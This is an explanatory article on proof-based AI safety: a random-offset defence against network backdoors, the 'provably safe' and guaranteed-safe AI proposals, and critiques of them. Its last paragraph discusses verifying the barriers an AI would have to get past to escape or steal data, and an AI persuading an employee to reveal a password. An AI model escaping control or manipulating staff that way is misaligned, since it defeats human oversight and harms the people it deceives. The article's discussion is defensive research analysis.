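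A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, which removes the hiding place used in the second construction. Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues proposed another defence in 2024, for cases where the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose a network should multiply its input by 3, but an attacker has made it return −6 when the input is 2. The defender picks a random number, such as 5, and runs the network on 5 and on 2 + 5 = 7. Subtracting the outputs gives 21 − 15 = 6, the correct answer for 2, without running the network on the input that triggers the backdoor. This works because the correct rule is linear, but approving a loan or answering a question follows no such rule.

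### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to be central to making advanced AI safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that the hardware running powerful AI, and any machines the AI operates, should provably obey certain rules. Their examples include a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

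*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a more general scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. The proof may be about an action or piece of code the AI system proposes, rather than the system's parameters. A simple, trusted program can then check the proof even if nobody understands the AI system that wrote it.

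Andrew Dickson's main objection, in a detailed critique published in 2024, is close to the one James Fetzer made about programs in 1988, that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal methods on software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Their proofs concerned bugs in the code and did not guarantee a successful landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on a Mars mission.

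Dickson also argues that nobody can build the models that the most important proofs would need. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was close to the limit of what researchers could do. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the body as its starting point. A buyer would also have to confirm that the physical machine is the one described in the proof.

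Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model of the world is accurate, and would rather spend that effort studying the dangers directly.

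Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that they can be verified. He added that physicists already know the laws governing everyday events, and that engineers have reliable simplified models based on those laws. Other readers thought Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the proposals made. For instance, preventing a synthesizer from making a listed pathogen is a much narrower goal than proving that every sequence it makes is harmless.

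Narrowing the goal makes a proof more plausible. A machine could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove that it never makes one on the list. But it might still make a dangerous sequence that isn't listed. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't solve this, because nobody can use them to calculate what a new virus will do to a person.

A similar difficulty arises with software alone. One critic asked Omohundro how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet. The specification would have to describe every system the program might reach.

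### Do the software proofs of 2026 change the argument?

In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate, and argued that this would make verification cheap. This was largely right for software, where the AI-written proofs of 2026 have mostly answered the objection that proofs about ordinary programs cost too much.

AI agents could probably write many of the compact proofs that researchers have been writing by hand, and Vibecheck shows that they can help build good verification tools. But no author, human or AI, can shorten a proof if the network has no simple structure to exploit. The brute-force proof for a sequence of four numbers takes 140 trillion steps, and each additional number multiplies the number of cases by 64.

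The software proofs don't supply the missing specifications either. Their own specifications came from existing tests or from people who could state precisely what a kernel or an encrypted message service should guarantee. No comparable statement exists for "this answer will not mislead anyone" or "this plan will not harm anyone". So far, AI has helped with proving before it has helped with modelling the world, as Dickson had expected.

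The new proofs best support a more modest part of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, which is to verify the software that an AI system would have to get past to escape or steal data. This software includes operating systems, encryption and access controls, which often have rules that engineers can state precisely. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for research on the safety of the AI systems themselves. A proof that nobody can log in to a server without the password doesn't rule out an AI system persuading an employee to reveal it.
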